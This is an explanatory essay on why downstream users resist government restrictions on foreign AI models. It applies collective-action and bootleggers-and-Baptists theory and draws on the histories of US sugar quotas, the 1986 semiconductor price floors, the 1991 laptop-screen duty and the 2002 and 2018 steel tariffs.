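# Why restrictions on foreign AI models face resistance from downstream users

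## Who gains and who pays when a foreign AI model is restricted

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on data. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and few companies do it. Many more use a model trained by another company to build something else, such as a customer-service tool or a coding assistant. A company or public body that does this is a *downstream user*. The term also covers buyers of other inputs, such as a sweet factory that buys sugar.

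A *foreign AI model* is one made by a developer in another country, whether people use it over the internet or download it and run it locally. Governments may restrict such models because they fear foreign surveillance or censorship, because they worry about accidents and misuse, or because domestic developers ask for protection. These restrictions hurt both the foreign developer, which loses customers, and the domestic firms that built products on its model, which lose an input. Steel tariffs have long had a similar effect on carmakers, who pay more for steel and can lobby against the tariffs.

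A government's options for restricting a foreign model depend on how people access it. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (a channel through which one program calls another), and the provider can cut them off within hours. An *open-weight model* has weights that its developer has published, so anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt a copy. A firm that has a copy on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer does, so a ban has to apply to the firm itself. Some developers offer both. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs an app and a programming interface and also publishes weights, so an American firm can run a DeepSeek model on its own machines without sending any data to China.

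A *model-access restriction* is any rule that limits who may use a model. These restrictions take roughly five forms, and a single law can combine several.

| Form | What the rule requires | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Government-device ban | Officials may not use the model on state-owned phones and computers | Public bodies and their staff |
| Contractor ban | Companies that sell to the government may not use the model, either for that work or at all | Suppliers, including those with the model buried inside software they bought |
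| Disclosure duty | Companies must tell customers or a regulator which foreign model they use | Downstream users whose customers dislike the answer |
| Licence requirement | Nobody may supply or use the model without official permission | Applicants, above all small ones, for whom the paperwork is a larger share of revenue |
| Full ban | No commercial use | Every downstream user |

Two firms under the same rule can lose very different amounts. A firm loses less if it has a good *substitute*, an unrestricted product of acceptable price and quality, and if its *switching cost*, the one-off time and money needed to replace something already in use, is low. A company that calls a hosted model through a standard interface may only have to change a few lines of code and retest its product. A company that has spent months training an open-weight model further on its own records would have to repeat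 that work on another model, and might have to pay monthly for the replacement when the original was free to download.

### When a group will lobby

A firm that loses from a restriction will not necessarily do anything about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The political scientist Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that democratic theory had until then relied on the idea that people who would jointly benefit from something tend to organise to get it.

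Olson's objection starts from the nature of the prize. A change in policy is a collective good for the group it helps, meaning that no member can be shut out of it. If Congress grants a steel tariff, every steelmaker enjoys the higher price, including the ones that paid nothing towards the campaign. Each would therefore rather let the others pay. The question for any single member is whether its own slice of the benefit is worth the whole cost of getting it. Write V for the value of the policy to the entire group, F for the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C for the cost of the campaign. The member will pay for the campaign alone if

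F × V > C, or, dividing by V, F > C / V.

Olson argued that when at least one member meets this condition, somebody will presumably act. As a group grows, F tends to shrink for each member, so the condition gets harder to meet even when V is very large.

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a ban on a foreign model. Four domestic developers expect the ban to bring them $400 million a year in extra profit, split evenly, and a serious lobbying campaign costs $5 million. For each developer, F is 1/4 and C / V is 1/80, so the condition holds easily, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign to gain $100 million. The ban would also cost 5,000 downstream users $90,000 each. Their combined loss is $450 million, more than the developers would gain. But for each user, F is 1/5,000 and C / V is 1/90, so the condition fails, and no firm would spend $5 million to save $90,000.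 The customers of those firms, perhaps 50 million people who would each pay $2 more a year, have too little at stake even to write a letter.

The developers here have a *concentrated interest*, meaning that each stands to gain or lose a lot and there are few enough of them that each has reason to lobby. The customers have a *diffuse interest*, a loss spread so thinly that few of them have reason to lobby. The downstream users could fall into either group, depending largely on how unequal they are. If one of the 5,000 would lose $10 million, that firm meets the condition on its own and pays for the campaign, and the other 4,999 get the benefit free. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

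These sums are for a campaign that is certain to succeed. If a campaign raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points, each developer's expected gain falls to $10 million, which is still twice the cost of campaigning. The large downstream user's expected gain falls to $1 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't campaign, like the other downstream users.

A group that fails the test can still organise if it can reward members who pay or penalise those who do not. Olson called these rewards and penalties selective incentives. A trade association, for example, might give its members legal advice or market data that outsiders cannot get, and fund its lobbying from their dues.

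The theory has critics. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, pointed out that very large constituencies, such as women or Black Americans, have produced much larger social movements than small ones have, which makes sense if larger groups contain more resources and more possible contributors. Oliver also quotes earlier work on student demonstrations, which argued that a protest needs a minimum number of committed people to start and that a bigger university is more likely to have them. This correction is fair, and it fits the inequality better than it first seems to. Resistance depends on who the most motivated members are, and group size is only a rough guide to that. Among 5,000 downstream users, there is a better chance than among 50 of finding one with a very large loss, or a founder who takes up the cause on principle.

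### Sugar quotas and price support

The United States has taxed imported sugar since 1789 and has run its current system of support since 1981. The fullest account of who gains from this system is *Sugar Program* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The system has three main parts. The first is a loan that works as a price floor. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lends to processors, the factories that turn cane and beets into sugar, and takes sugar as collateral. A July 2025 law set the national loan rate at 24.00 cents a pound for raw cane sugar and 32.77 cents for refined beet sugar (USDA, 2025). If the market price of raw sugar falls to 22 cents, a processor can hand over the sugar, keep the 24 cents and owe nothing. The second part is a limit on imports. The duty on raw sugar is well under a cent a pound within a quota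 and 15.36 cents above it. Sugar from Mexico, nearly half of all imports, comes in under separate 2014 agreements that set minimum prices and maximum quantities. The third part is a cap on the total amount domestic processors may sell, which must be at least 85 percent of expected American consumption.

A 2002 rule requires USDA to run the sugar programme at no cost to the Treasury as far as possible. To avoid forfeited sugar, USDA has to keep supply tight enough that the market price stays above the loan rate. Buyers of sugar therefore pay for the support, and very little of it appears in the federal budget, where a legislator might look for savings.

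In 2022 American wholesale buyers paid 52.3 cents a pound for refined beet sugar, when the world price was 24.2 cents. GAO noted that this gap somewhat overstates the effect of the US sugar programme, because shipping costs money and the world price would rise if Americans bought more abroad. The US International Trade Commission estimated, using a model, that the programme raised the price of imported refined sugar by 55 percent. The studies that GAO reviewed estimate that producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year and that sugar users lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

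The gain averages about $100,000 to $190,000 for each of the roughly 14,000 sugar farms that GAO counted in 2022. Consumers' share of the cost averages about $3 to $10 a person, so almost none of them will spend time on sugar policy.

The consumers' silence is easy to explain, then. The growers are more puzzling than people usually allow, because 14,000 is not a small group, and a farmer who gains $190,000 would not pay for a $5 million campaign either. Two features of the industry get round this. One is inequality. The largest 1 percent of farms planted 25 percent of the acreage in 2022. If the benefits follow the acreage, about 140 farms share some $350 million to $675 million, or $2.5 million to $4.8 million each, every year. (GAO's count also treats each rental arrangement as a separate farm, so the number of actual farmers is smaller and the gain to each of them larger.)

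The other feature is who owns the factories. Only 13 processors received a share of the sales cap in fiscal year 2022, and at least 11 of them were farmer cooperatives or belonged to families or companies that also own sugar farms. Divided among 13 processors, the same gain comes to between $108 million and $208 million each, which satisfies Olson's condition many times over. *Two Crops, One Commodity*, a page by the American Sugar Alliance, the growers' lobby, says that all beet processors are farmer-owned cooperatives. Beets are heavy and spoil quickly, so a beet farmer needs a factory nearby. A cooperative can pay for lobbying before it divides its earnings, so its members can't easily benefit from the quota without helping to defend it.

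GAO's estimates of gains and losses rest on studies from 2000, 2002 and 2020, and the market has changed since. The 2025 law raised the price floor by 22 percent for raw sugar and 29 percent for refined beet sugar. Prices paid to farmers had fallen over two years by 26 percent for beets and 13 percent for cane, according to growers' figures in The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*. *Sugar Tariff Debate Builds As Imports Pressure Growers* (St. James, 2026) reported industry leaders' complaints about rising "Tier 2" imports, sugar that comes in above the quota and is charged the full duty. The gain per farm today could be well above or below the 2022 average, but it would still be far larger than the $10 loss per consumer.

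Growers dispute GAO's account. American Sugar Alliance's *Farm Policy Experts Respond to Inaccuracies in GAO Sugar Report* argues that the auditors ignored what users get out of the policy, notably a domestic supply chain. Growers also argue that foreign subsidies push the world price artificially low. This argument has some merit, since governments worldwide support sugar more than any other farm good. But support made up 42 percent of American sugar farmers' receipts in 2021, compared with 17 percent in India and nothing in Brazil, the largest exporter, so foreign subsidies cannot fully explain the price gap.

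### Why the confectioners lost

Companies that buy sugar as an ingredient sit between the growers and the shoppers. Sugar accounts for as much as 9 to 10 percent of material costs in confectionery and chocolate. One study in GAO's review estimated that the sugar programme had cut American output of chocolate and confectionery by 34 percent and left the confectionery workforce in 2020 about 31 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. *The High Price of Federal Sugar Policy*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the programme, cites a 2006 Commerce Department finding that three confectionery jobs were lost for every job in growing and harvesting sugar.

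These companies are organised through the National Confectioners Association and the Sweetener Users Association. In March 2018, the two groups led other manufacturers into a joint alliance to change the sugar programme (Thompson-Richards, 2018, *Alliance for Fair Sugar Policy forms*). Lobbying by buyers of an input against protection for its domestic makers is called *counter-lobbying*, and economists have since modelled it formally and tested it across many industries. Sugar buyers lobbied this way for decades without getting the programme repealed.

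Olson's theory is consistent with this. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that Olson was mainly asking how a group gets its members to pay for lobbying. Which of two organised groups wins is a separate question, and four factors seem to have decided it in the case of sugar.

The sugar growers stayed united. Cane grows in hot climates and beets in temperate ones, and their growers compete for the same customers, but both groups lobby through the American Sugar Alliance. The sales cap helps limit conflict between them by fixing the split at roughly 46 percent cane and 54 percent beet. The growers have also had allies outside the sugar industry. GAO's earlier *Sugar Program* review, from 1993, observed that high sugar prices also benefit corn growers and the makers of corn syrup, the cheaper sweetener that food companies turn to.

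Sugar buyers were harder to unite because sugar matters a great deal to a maker of boiled sweets and hardly at all to many other food companies. Sugar users told GAO that they pass most of the extra cost on to their customers, which they can do partly because their American rivals pay the same inflated price. They are hurt by lower overall sales and competition from sweets made abroad. GAO's older modelling put the manufacturers' share of the total cost anywhere from zero to 55 percent, up to $1.8 billion a year, depending on how much they pass on. Companies that may be losing almost nothing or a great deal will struggle to agree on how hard to fight.

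Another factor is the farm bill, the much larger law in which Congress has usually renewed the sugar programme. DLA Piper (2026) describes the latest House version as an omnibus with about $1.5 trillion in spending, from food aid for poor households to crop insurance. Sugar crops bring in less than 1 percent of American farmers' receipts, but farmers grow them in at least thirteen states, which elect 26 of the 100 senators. A member of Congress from a city who cares about food aid and a member from a beet district who cares about sugar can both get what they want by voting for the package. To remove the sugar programme, confectioners must persuade a majority to reopen a deal that already gives most members something they want. Nobody publishes a record of such trades, so we can only infer how much they matter, but they would explain how so small a crop keeps such strong protection.

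Industry representatives also told GAO that some confectioners had moved production to Mexico or Canada instead of updating or expanding their American plants. A company that moves its factory to Ontario pays the Canadian price for sugar there, so it no longer has a reason to fund a campaign in Washington. It also no longer provides the American jobs that a local representative might want to protect. The firms that use the most sugar gain the most from leaving, so the coalition probably lost some of its keenest members. A software company might do something similar by running a restricted model through a foreign subsidiary, if the rule allows it.

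Sugar producers and confectioners have recently settled their long fight. Bloomberg Government's *Big Sugar and Candy Make Nice in Washington Lobbying War Detente* (2025) traces the change to a meeting of more than 40 lobbyists from both sides at a Washington hotel. By June 2024, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Sugar and confectionery trade groups commend Farm Bill progress* (2024), the confectioners were praising sugar provisions in the draft farm bills. The farm bill stalled, but American Sugar Alliance's *Statement on the Farm, Food, and National Security Act* (2026) records that the House committee's 2024 changes became law a year later as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Sweetener Users Association, which had usually tried to keep loan rates down, supported the increase.

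In return, the buyers got a measure meant to make sugar imports arrive on time. The government divides part of the import quota among exporting countries using a method based on 40-year-old data, and some of those countries do not fill their share. GAO had found that fewer imports arrive than planned, and confectioners described having to halt production, cancel orders or pay double when supplies ran short. Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)* lists a provision requiring USDA to reallocate unused quota by 1 March, and Agri-Pulse's *Policymakers stress support for sugar program, tout recent wins, priorities* reports that users welcomed it. The higher loan rates run through 2031, according to the same article.

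On the terms above, the deal looks like a good bargain for the growers, though Bloomberg Government calls it a rare concession by them. They got a higher price floor for years in exchange for letting in sugar that the quotas were meant to let in anyway. The deal was still rational for the buyers. The National Confectioners Association now asks for "targeted reforms" on its *Chocolate, Candy, Gum, and Mints* page, and a company that has given up on repeal can still care very much whether a delivery arrives. Downstream users of a restricted AI model may likewise seek exemptions and longer deadlines instead of fighting the rule itself.

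### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sugar growers who ask for quotas talk about unfair foreign subsidies and a secure domestic supply, though the quotas also make them richer. The economist Bruce Yandle built a theory of regulation around this pairing of private gain with public reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he wrote in 1983 as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the example of American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close that day.

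The Baptists and the bootleggers need never meet. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers have a financial stake that keeps them pressing for the rule year after year. Yandle added a third party, the regulators, who try to avoid making mistakes, annoying legislators, and taking on difficult enforcement. They prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, such as a ban on every model from a named country. Testing each model for hidden flaws and deciding case by case is more complicated, and an official who approves a model that later causes harm will get the blame.

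Yandle also thought such rules were hard to remove. An existing regulation is the result of a costly political struggle, and the people who paid for it will defend it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle went further, arguing that "durable social regulation" comes about when two distinctly different groups both demand it. The 1983 article allows for change when costs shift, when new information shows who is paying, or when new technology leaves protected firms held back by their own protection, as happened in American telephones. Technology, costs and information all change quickly in AI, which is some reason to expect restrictions on models to be less durable than sugar quotas.

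When a government restricts a foreign AI model, the bootleggers would be domestic developers who sell a competing one. The Baptists could be several groups, among them people worried about espionage or censorship and people worried about dangerous misuse. The government may listen to different groups depending on who is in office. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper that draws on its author's years in government, found that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. Whether an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, disputed in 2026, would fit Yandle's pattern depends on who is asking for it and what they sell. Even if bootleggers support a ban, the Baptists may still be right, because a model can be both a real security risk and an inconvenient competitor.

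The theory matters most for restrictions that aim at safety, because protection from AI accidents or misuse is a diffuse benefit. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $30 billion of damage by one percentage point. The expected saving is $300 million a year, or about 90 cents for each American. Suppose the rule also costs 5,000 downstream users $20,000 each, or $100 million in total. On these invented figures, the rule's benefits are three times its costs, yet a firm losing $20,000 has a reason to join a trade association and complain, while a person with an expected saving of 90 cents has no reason to organize in the rule's defense. Sugar farmers know what their quota is worth, but people who escape an accident because of a safety rule will usually never find out.

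So support for such a rule has to come from people who act on principle or from firms that profit from it. If a safety rule binds only a foreign model, domestic developers who sell a substitute have a motive to support it, and they could act as the growers did in the sugar case. If the rule also binds domestic developers, they join the downstream users in opposing it, leaving only the people who act on principle to support it.

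## Memory chips and flat-panel displays, 1986 to 1993

American computer makers opposed two restrictions on Japanese components between 1986 and 1993, with more success than the confectioners had. Both restrictions ended. The computer makers negotiated a change to the memory chip restriction with the American chip makers who had asked for protection, and several moved production abroad during the dispute over laptop screens.

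### The price floors of 1986

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), the economist Douglas Irwin traces the chip dispute to a collapse in the price of DRAMs, the standard memory chips that hold a computer's working data. The price of a 256K DRAM, a common size at the time, fell from $31 to $3 between early 1984 and mid-1985. Intel, Motorola and others stopped making DRAMs, and soon only Texas Instruments and Micron among American firms still sold them to other companies. The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose to 75 percent.

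The chip makers blamed dumping, which means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home or less than it costs to make. American producers can ask for an extra import duty to offset the difference. Micron asked for one in June 1985, and Intel and two other firms then asked for one on EPROMs, another type of memory chip. The Commerce Department later opened a case of its own. The department's preliminary duties ranged from about 20 to 188 percent. Japan agreed to a settlement on 30 July 1986 to avoid the duties.

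Japan promised to encourage its companies to buy more foreign chips, and a secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation of a 20 percent share of the Japanese market within five years. Japan also promised to stop dumping. To enforce this in the United States, the Commerce Department collected each Japanese company's production costs and used them to set a minimum price for that company's chips every quarter. For example, if a company's full cost was $2.00 a chip, the department would add 8 percent, the minimum profit that the law assumed, and set the minimum price at $2.16.

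The cost of making a chip falls quickly, so price floors based on old data are too high. The Commerce Department issued its first floors in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Better data lowered the next quarter's floors. But chips remained cheaper abroad, and traders smuggled them in from Canada and Mexico (about 25,000 would fit in the boot of a car).

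American negotiators also expected Japan to stop dumping in other countries. Japan's trade ministry could do this only by pressing companies to produce and export less. Companies complied more readily after April 1987, when President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Then demand for computers surged and chips ran short. The price of a 256K DRAM, which would normally have kept falling, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the increase mainly to demand, with the production cuts making it worse. EPROMs also had price floors, but their price did not jump, because American firms had never stopped making them and Japanese firms had much less of the market.

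### How computer makers organised

Computer makers could have objected in 1985, before there was an agreement. Some belonged to the chip makers' lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which had admitted IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other firms that made chips for their own computers. These firms also bought many chips and wanted low prices, so they kept the SIA from filing a dumping complaint, but they could not stop individual companies from filing. Other chip users belonged to the American Electronics Association, which wrote to the government in support of the SIA's complaint about access to the Japanese market. These users did not expect a settlement to raise their costs, and they assumed the high preliminary duties were a bargaining tool.

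When the first price floors came out, the electronics association warned that its members might have to move production overseas. But its members also included chip makers, and it was too diverse to run a campaign. In July 1988 the computer maker Tandem asked the association's board to seek changes to the agreement, and the board essentially ignored the request. So in early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a separate group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, and invited other computer makers to join for $50,000 each. Olson would expect such a group to lobby because it had a few large members who were each losing a lot.

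The new group told the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, that it did not want the agreement extended when it expired in 1991. The SIA wanted to keep it. The negotiator's office could not bargain with Japan while two large American industries disagreed, so it told them to settle it themselves.

They announced a joint position in October 1990. It called for ending the price floors and keeping the 20 percent target, with the deadline moved back a year to the end of 1992. It also called for giving chip makers a faster procedure for new dumping complaints. The agreement the two governments reached in June 1991 kept to these terms, apart from what an American negotiator called technical matters.

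This bargain worked because the two sides cared about different parts of the agreement. Computer makers cared little how many foreign chips Japan bought, as long as they did not bear any penalties. American chip makers wanted sales in Japan, and most no longer made DRAMs, so they lost little by giving up the floors on DRAM prices. The joint statement called the floors a success, which must have made them easier to give up. American companies that use Chinese AI models might reach a similar bargain with domestic developers if the two sides want different things from a rule.

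The price floors were worth a great deal to the two American firms that still sold DRAMs. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The bargain between the two trade associations did not bind Micron, which could still take legal action on its own. In April 1992 it filed a new dumping complaint against South Korean firms, and it opposed a settlement in which South Korea offered to open its own market to American chips. The final duties were only 0.74 to 7.19 percent.

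### Whether the floors were worth it

The chip makers had a serious argument. Their Japanese rivals were large companies, often with a bank as shareholder, and they kept building factories through slumps that forced American firms to cut back. If those firms left the market, computer makers and the armed forces would depend on a few foreign suppliers. The Central Intelligence Agency shared this concern, as did the Defense Science Board in a 1987 report.

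Irwin doubts that the low prices of 1985 were an attack on American firms. Once a chip factory exists, making one more chip costs little, so firms keep producing when demand is weak and prices collapse. This had happened in 1974 and 1975, before Japanese competition mattered, and in 1985 the Japanese firms lost money too. This is a good argument against the charge of dumping, but it doesn't address the worry about dependence. In the shortage of 1988, which the agreement had helped to cause, American buyers complained that Japanese suppliers were denying them chips. This was the kind of problem the chip makers had warned about.

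The floors were a poor remedy for dependence. None of the American firms that had left the DRAM market came back. Several chip and computer companies planned a joint factory, U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990, partly because Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to buying its chips. High prices also sped up the entry of South Korean firms such as Samsung. Irwin cites rough estimates that the agreement cost buyers $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million. By those figures, about 70% of what buyers lost went to foreign producers. The best evidence in favour of the floors is Micron, which survived and later became one of the world's three largest DRAM makers, though the surge in demand would have helped it anyway.

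### The duty on laptop screens

In July 1990 seven small American companies asked for duties on flat-panel displays from Japan. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain High-Information Content Flat Panel Displays and Display Glass Therefor from Japan* (1991) lists six firms then producing such screens in the United States. Only one, OIS Optical Imaging Systems in Michigan, made active-matrix screens, in which every dot has its own electronic switch. These screens gave a sharper, faster picture than ordinary liquid crystal displays. The other firms made plasma or electroluminescent screens, which emit their own light. Those screens sold mainly for medical, industrial and military equipment.

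In a dumping case, the Commerce Department calculates the margin by which the import price falls below fair value, and the Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. Commerce set the margin for active-matrix screens at 62.67 percent, based on the sales of one Japanese company, Hosiden, whose main American customer was Apple. The margin for electroluminescent screens was 7.02 percent. Commerce found no significant dumping of plasma screens and dropped ordinary liquid crystal displays from the case because none of the petitioners made them.

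The computer companies argued that they had no American substitute. Apple told the Commission that it had considered OIS for its Macintosh Portable and had rejected it at the first of three stages, before discussing price, because OIS could not manufacture in volume. An electroluminescent screen would have used far too much power. IBM argued that plasma and electroluminescent screens had no realistic prospect of practical full colour. Compaq had declined a joint development programme with Planar, the largest of the petitioners, in 1987, citing the cost and the difficulty of telling which technology would win. If these companies were right, a duty would make their laptops more expensive without sending any orders to OIS.

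Three of the four commissioners nevertheless found injury, on 26 August 1991. They treated all the flat screens in the case as a single product, so they could count the losses of firms that made no active-matrix screens. Their main concern was that American firms could not win large orders without a factory, and investors would not pay for a factory while Japanese firms dominated the market. They thought a fairly modest commitment from one big computer maker could have drawn in other investors. There was some support for this view. In May 1991, three months after Commerce's preliminary ruling, the glass maker Guardian Industries agreed to put $10.5 million into OIS. But OIS planned its factory mainly for military and aircraft displays, so Apple would still have needed a Japanese supplier.

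Anne Brunsdale, the acting chairman, dissented. She asked whether Apple would have bought from OIS if Hosiden's screens had cost 62.7 percent more, and found no evidence that it would. Even at that price, she wrote, the Japanese screens might have been much cheaper than the American ones. In her view, the petitioners had a real problem, but dumping had not caused it. On Apple's order, her reasoning is more convincing than the majority's. That order accounted for almost all of the active-matrix screens sold in the United States in 1990.

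Apple and IBM could testify on whether Japanese prices had hurt the screen makers, but their own losses from a duty were legally irrelevant. By law, the commissioners had to consider the volume of imports, their effect on prices and their impact on domestic producers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, objects that the statute forbids officials to consider the harm to firms that use the input. Defenders of the law focus on injury to producers, and Howell, a lawyer at the firm that had represented the SIA, points out in *Dumping* that the main international trade agreement has always allowed such duties when dumping injures a domestic industry. Chip users had been in a stronger position in 1990 because the chip agreement had an expiry date and the official renewing it needed the support of both industries.

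### Why laptop assembly left

The display duty applied to screens but not to finished computers that contained them. A company that assembled a laptop in Texas with a $1,000 Japanese screen would have owed $627 in duty on the screen. If it had assembled the same laptop in Ireland and shipped it to Texas, it would not have owed that duty.

Companies responded quickly. According to Tech Monitor, a trade publication, Hosiden announced that it would stop exporting the screens to the United States, after Apple and other customers had arranged to move laptop manufacturing to Europe and Asia, where Hosiden would supply them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Toshiba had announced it would move its active-matrix assembly from Irvine, California, to Japan. IBM and Compaq threatened to move laptop production too, and an IBM spokesperson likened the duty to an eviction notice. IBM also had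 an interest as a producer, since it made active-matrix screens abroad in a joint venture with Toshiba.

The potential cost of the duty explains the hurry. Hosiden exported $29 million of active-matrix screens in 1990, 60 percent of them to the United States. A 62.67 percent duty on those American sales would have come to about $11 million a year, most of it on screens for Apple.

An older tariff had the opposite effect, encouraging companies to assemble laptops in the United States. The 100 percent tariff on Japanese laptops, left over from the chip dispute, covered finished machines but not their parts, so importers brought in screens and other main parts in separate shipments, on different days, and assembled the laptops in the country. The government suspended that tariff on 1 August 1991. Less than four weeks later, the Commission ruled on screens, and American trade policy began to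 penalise companies for the domestic assembly of Japanese parts that it had previously rewarded.

The government could have closed this loophole by also charging the duty on imported computers, in proportion to the value of the screen inside, as Tech Monitor suggested. That would have removed the reason to move assembly abroad, but Americans would have paid more for their laptops. A restriction on a foreign AI model can leave the same loophole if it stops domestic companies from building on the model but lets in foreign software that runs on it.

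Moving abroad had been less useful in the chip dispute, because Japan was also supposed to keep its chip prices up in other countries. The SIA had insisted on this, partly to keep the United States from becoming a "high-price island". Computer makers that could not count on cheaper chips elsewhere had more reason to stay and oppose the price floors. This probably helps explain why they formed a lobby against the chip agreement but moved abroad in the display dispute.

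The prospect of a duty may have drawn one factory into the country. A week after the preliminary ruling in February 1991, Sharp said it would invest $30 million over two years in a Washington state plant where 250 workers would assemble flat screens. The company said the ruling had nothing to do with the decision (Los Angeles Times, *Sharp to Make Laptop Screens in U.S.*, 1991). The final duty covered the display glass as well as complete screens, so assembling Japanese active-matrix glass in Washington would not have avoided it.

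### How the duty ended

Japanese exporters appealed, and the Court of International Trade told the Commission to reconsider. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Commission found on 8 March 1993 that imports of electroluminescent displays had not injured an American industry. It upheld its finding on active-matrix screens, Tech Monitor reported, so the appeal did not remove the larger duty.

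The Commerce Department revoked the duty three months later, in June 1993. By then it had drawn wide criticism for driving laptop manufacturing overseas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Comes to Aid of U.S. Screen Makers* (1993). The Clinton administration still wanted an American display industry and was preparing to increase federal grants for display research. The Defense Department had already been giving chip makers $100 million a year for Sematech, a joint manufacturing research programme. Taxpayers paid for these grants, so computer makers had no particular reason to fight them.

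Apple said it would bring part of its production of two colour PowerBook laptops back to the United States, moving it from Ireland and Canada to Colorado, and Compaq welcomed the added flexibility. Tech Monitor doubted others would rush to follow, and judged that the industry the duty was meant to protect could never have met even 2% of demand.

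## The steel tariffs of 2002 and of 2018

American steel users have fought two sets of tariffs this century. President George W. Bush imposed the first in March 2002 and lifted it 21 months later. President Trump imposed the second in March 2018, and it was still in force in December 2026, at twice its original rate. Both sets taxed steel and faced largely the same opponents, so something other than the size of the users' losses must explain the different outcomes.

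*The Long-Term Impact of Steel Tariffs on U.S. Manufacturing* (Cox, 2022) cites an estimate of 80 jobs in industries that use steel for every job making it. But most firms that use steel are small, and steel matters much more to some than to others, so on Olson's theory they should find it harder to organise than the computer makers did.

### The tariffs of 2002

Bush used a *safeguard*, a temporary tariff that American law allows when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, even if the foreign sellers have done nothing unfair. The US International Trade Commission investigates the injury, and the president decides how to respond. Bush set tariffs of 8 to 30 percent on 171 steel products for three years, starting on 20 March 2002. On most flat-rolled steel, the kind used in car bodies and appliances, the rate was to fall from 30 percent to 24 and then 18. Bush exempted Canada,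 Mexico and most developing countries, and left out many products that users had trouble buying at home. His trade negotiator published three more lists of excluded products over the following year.

The steelmakers wanted time to restructure, and they used it. Thirty-one of them had filed for bankruptcy since January 1999. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Steel-Consuming Industries* (2003), three companies spent $3 billion buying weaker rivals, and the steelworkers' union let one of the three cut its workforce by 40 percent. Makers of flat-rolled steel went from losses to an operating margin of 3.1 percent in the first year of the tariffs, but their employment fell by 10 percent. The tariffs didn't reduce total imports of flat-rolled steel, because shipments from exempt countries rose from 4.9 to 8.8 million tons and more than replaced the steel the tariffs kept out.

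The users worked through the Consuming Industries Trade Action Coalition (CITAC), whose steel task force wanted Bush to end the tariffs at a review halfway through the three years. The law required the Commission to report at that point on whether steelmakers were adjusting to competition, but not on how the tariffs affected steelmakers' customers. Apple and IBM had faced the same problem in the display case. So CITAC went to Congress, where members introduced resolutions calling for a study of steel users (Congressional Research Service, 2003). In March 2003 the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee formally requested one.

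### Estimates of the harm to steel users

CITAC had by then published its own estimate in a press release, *More American Workers Lost Their Jobs Last Year* (2003), which blamed higher steel prices for the loss of nearly 200,000 jobs in 2002. Steel producers employed only about 190,000 people, so CITAC could say that higher prices had eliminated more jobs than steel producers had in total.

The estimate came from two consultants, Joseph Francois and Laura Baughman, whom CITAC's foundation had hired. Lake and Liu (2022), in *Local Labor Market Effects of the 2002 Bush Steel Tariffs*, explain how they got it. They took 36 months of data and fitted an equation of the form

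E = a + b × P + c × M,

where E is employment in steel-using industries, P is an index of steel prices and M is total manufacturing employment. The coefficient b shows how many jobs tend to disappear when the price of steel goes up, and they applied it to the price rise of 2002.

However, b covers a price rise from any cause. LTV, a large steelmaker, had shut down in late 2001, and American steel shipments fell from 8.6 million tons in October to 6.9 million in December, before the tariffs took effect. In its release, CITAC blamed tariffs for much of the price rise but conceded that there was not yet enough data to measure their exact share. Newspapers mostly dropped this caveat, and they were still quoting 200,000 as the number of jobs lost to the tariffs when Trump announced his own in 2018. The method is also fragile because the data series covers only 36 months, including a recession.

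The Economic Policy Institute's *Estimates of jobs lost and economic harm* (2018) criticises two other models by the same consultants. In their 2001 model, steel restrictions cost about 15,000 jobs if wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, and 144,000 if wages stay fixed. The Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, prefers the first assumption because most trade models make it, although assuming that everyone finds work is an odd way to count lost jobs. The Institute is right that the result depends heavily on the model, but its criticism does not apply to the 2003 estimate, which came from a regression that makes neither assumption.

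The Commission published its study of steel users in September 2003, after sending questionnaires to 1,800 steel buyers and getting 644 back. About half of the steel users who responded had faced higher prices since the tariffs began, and about half had struggled to get the steel they wanted. Forty-three percent could not pass on the price increases, while 19 percent could. Makers of car parts and fabricated steel reported the most harm. But most firms expected no change in employment or investment whether the tariffs stayed or went. The Commission also learned that someone had circulated a "tip sheet" urging companies to exaggerate. It compared the answers of the 34 respondents that had received the sheet with those of other firms in the same industries and found them similar.

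Only 7 percent of the firms had moved any production abroad. The Commission noted that firms may not make big changes in response to a measure that will soon end. The steel users mostly stayed and lobbied, whereas laptop makers had left within months of the display duty, which had no fixed end date.

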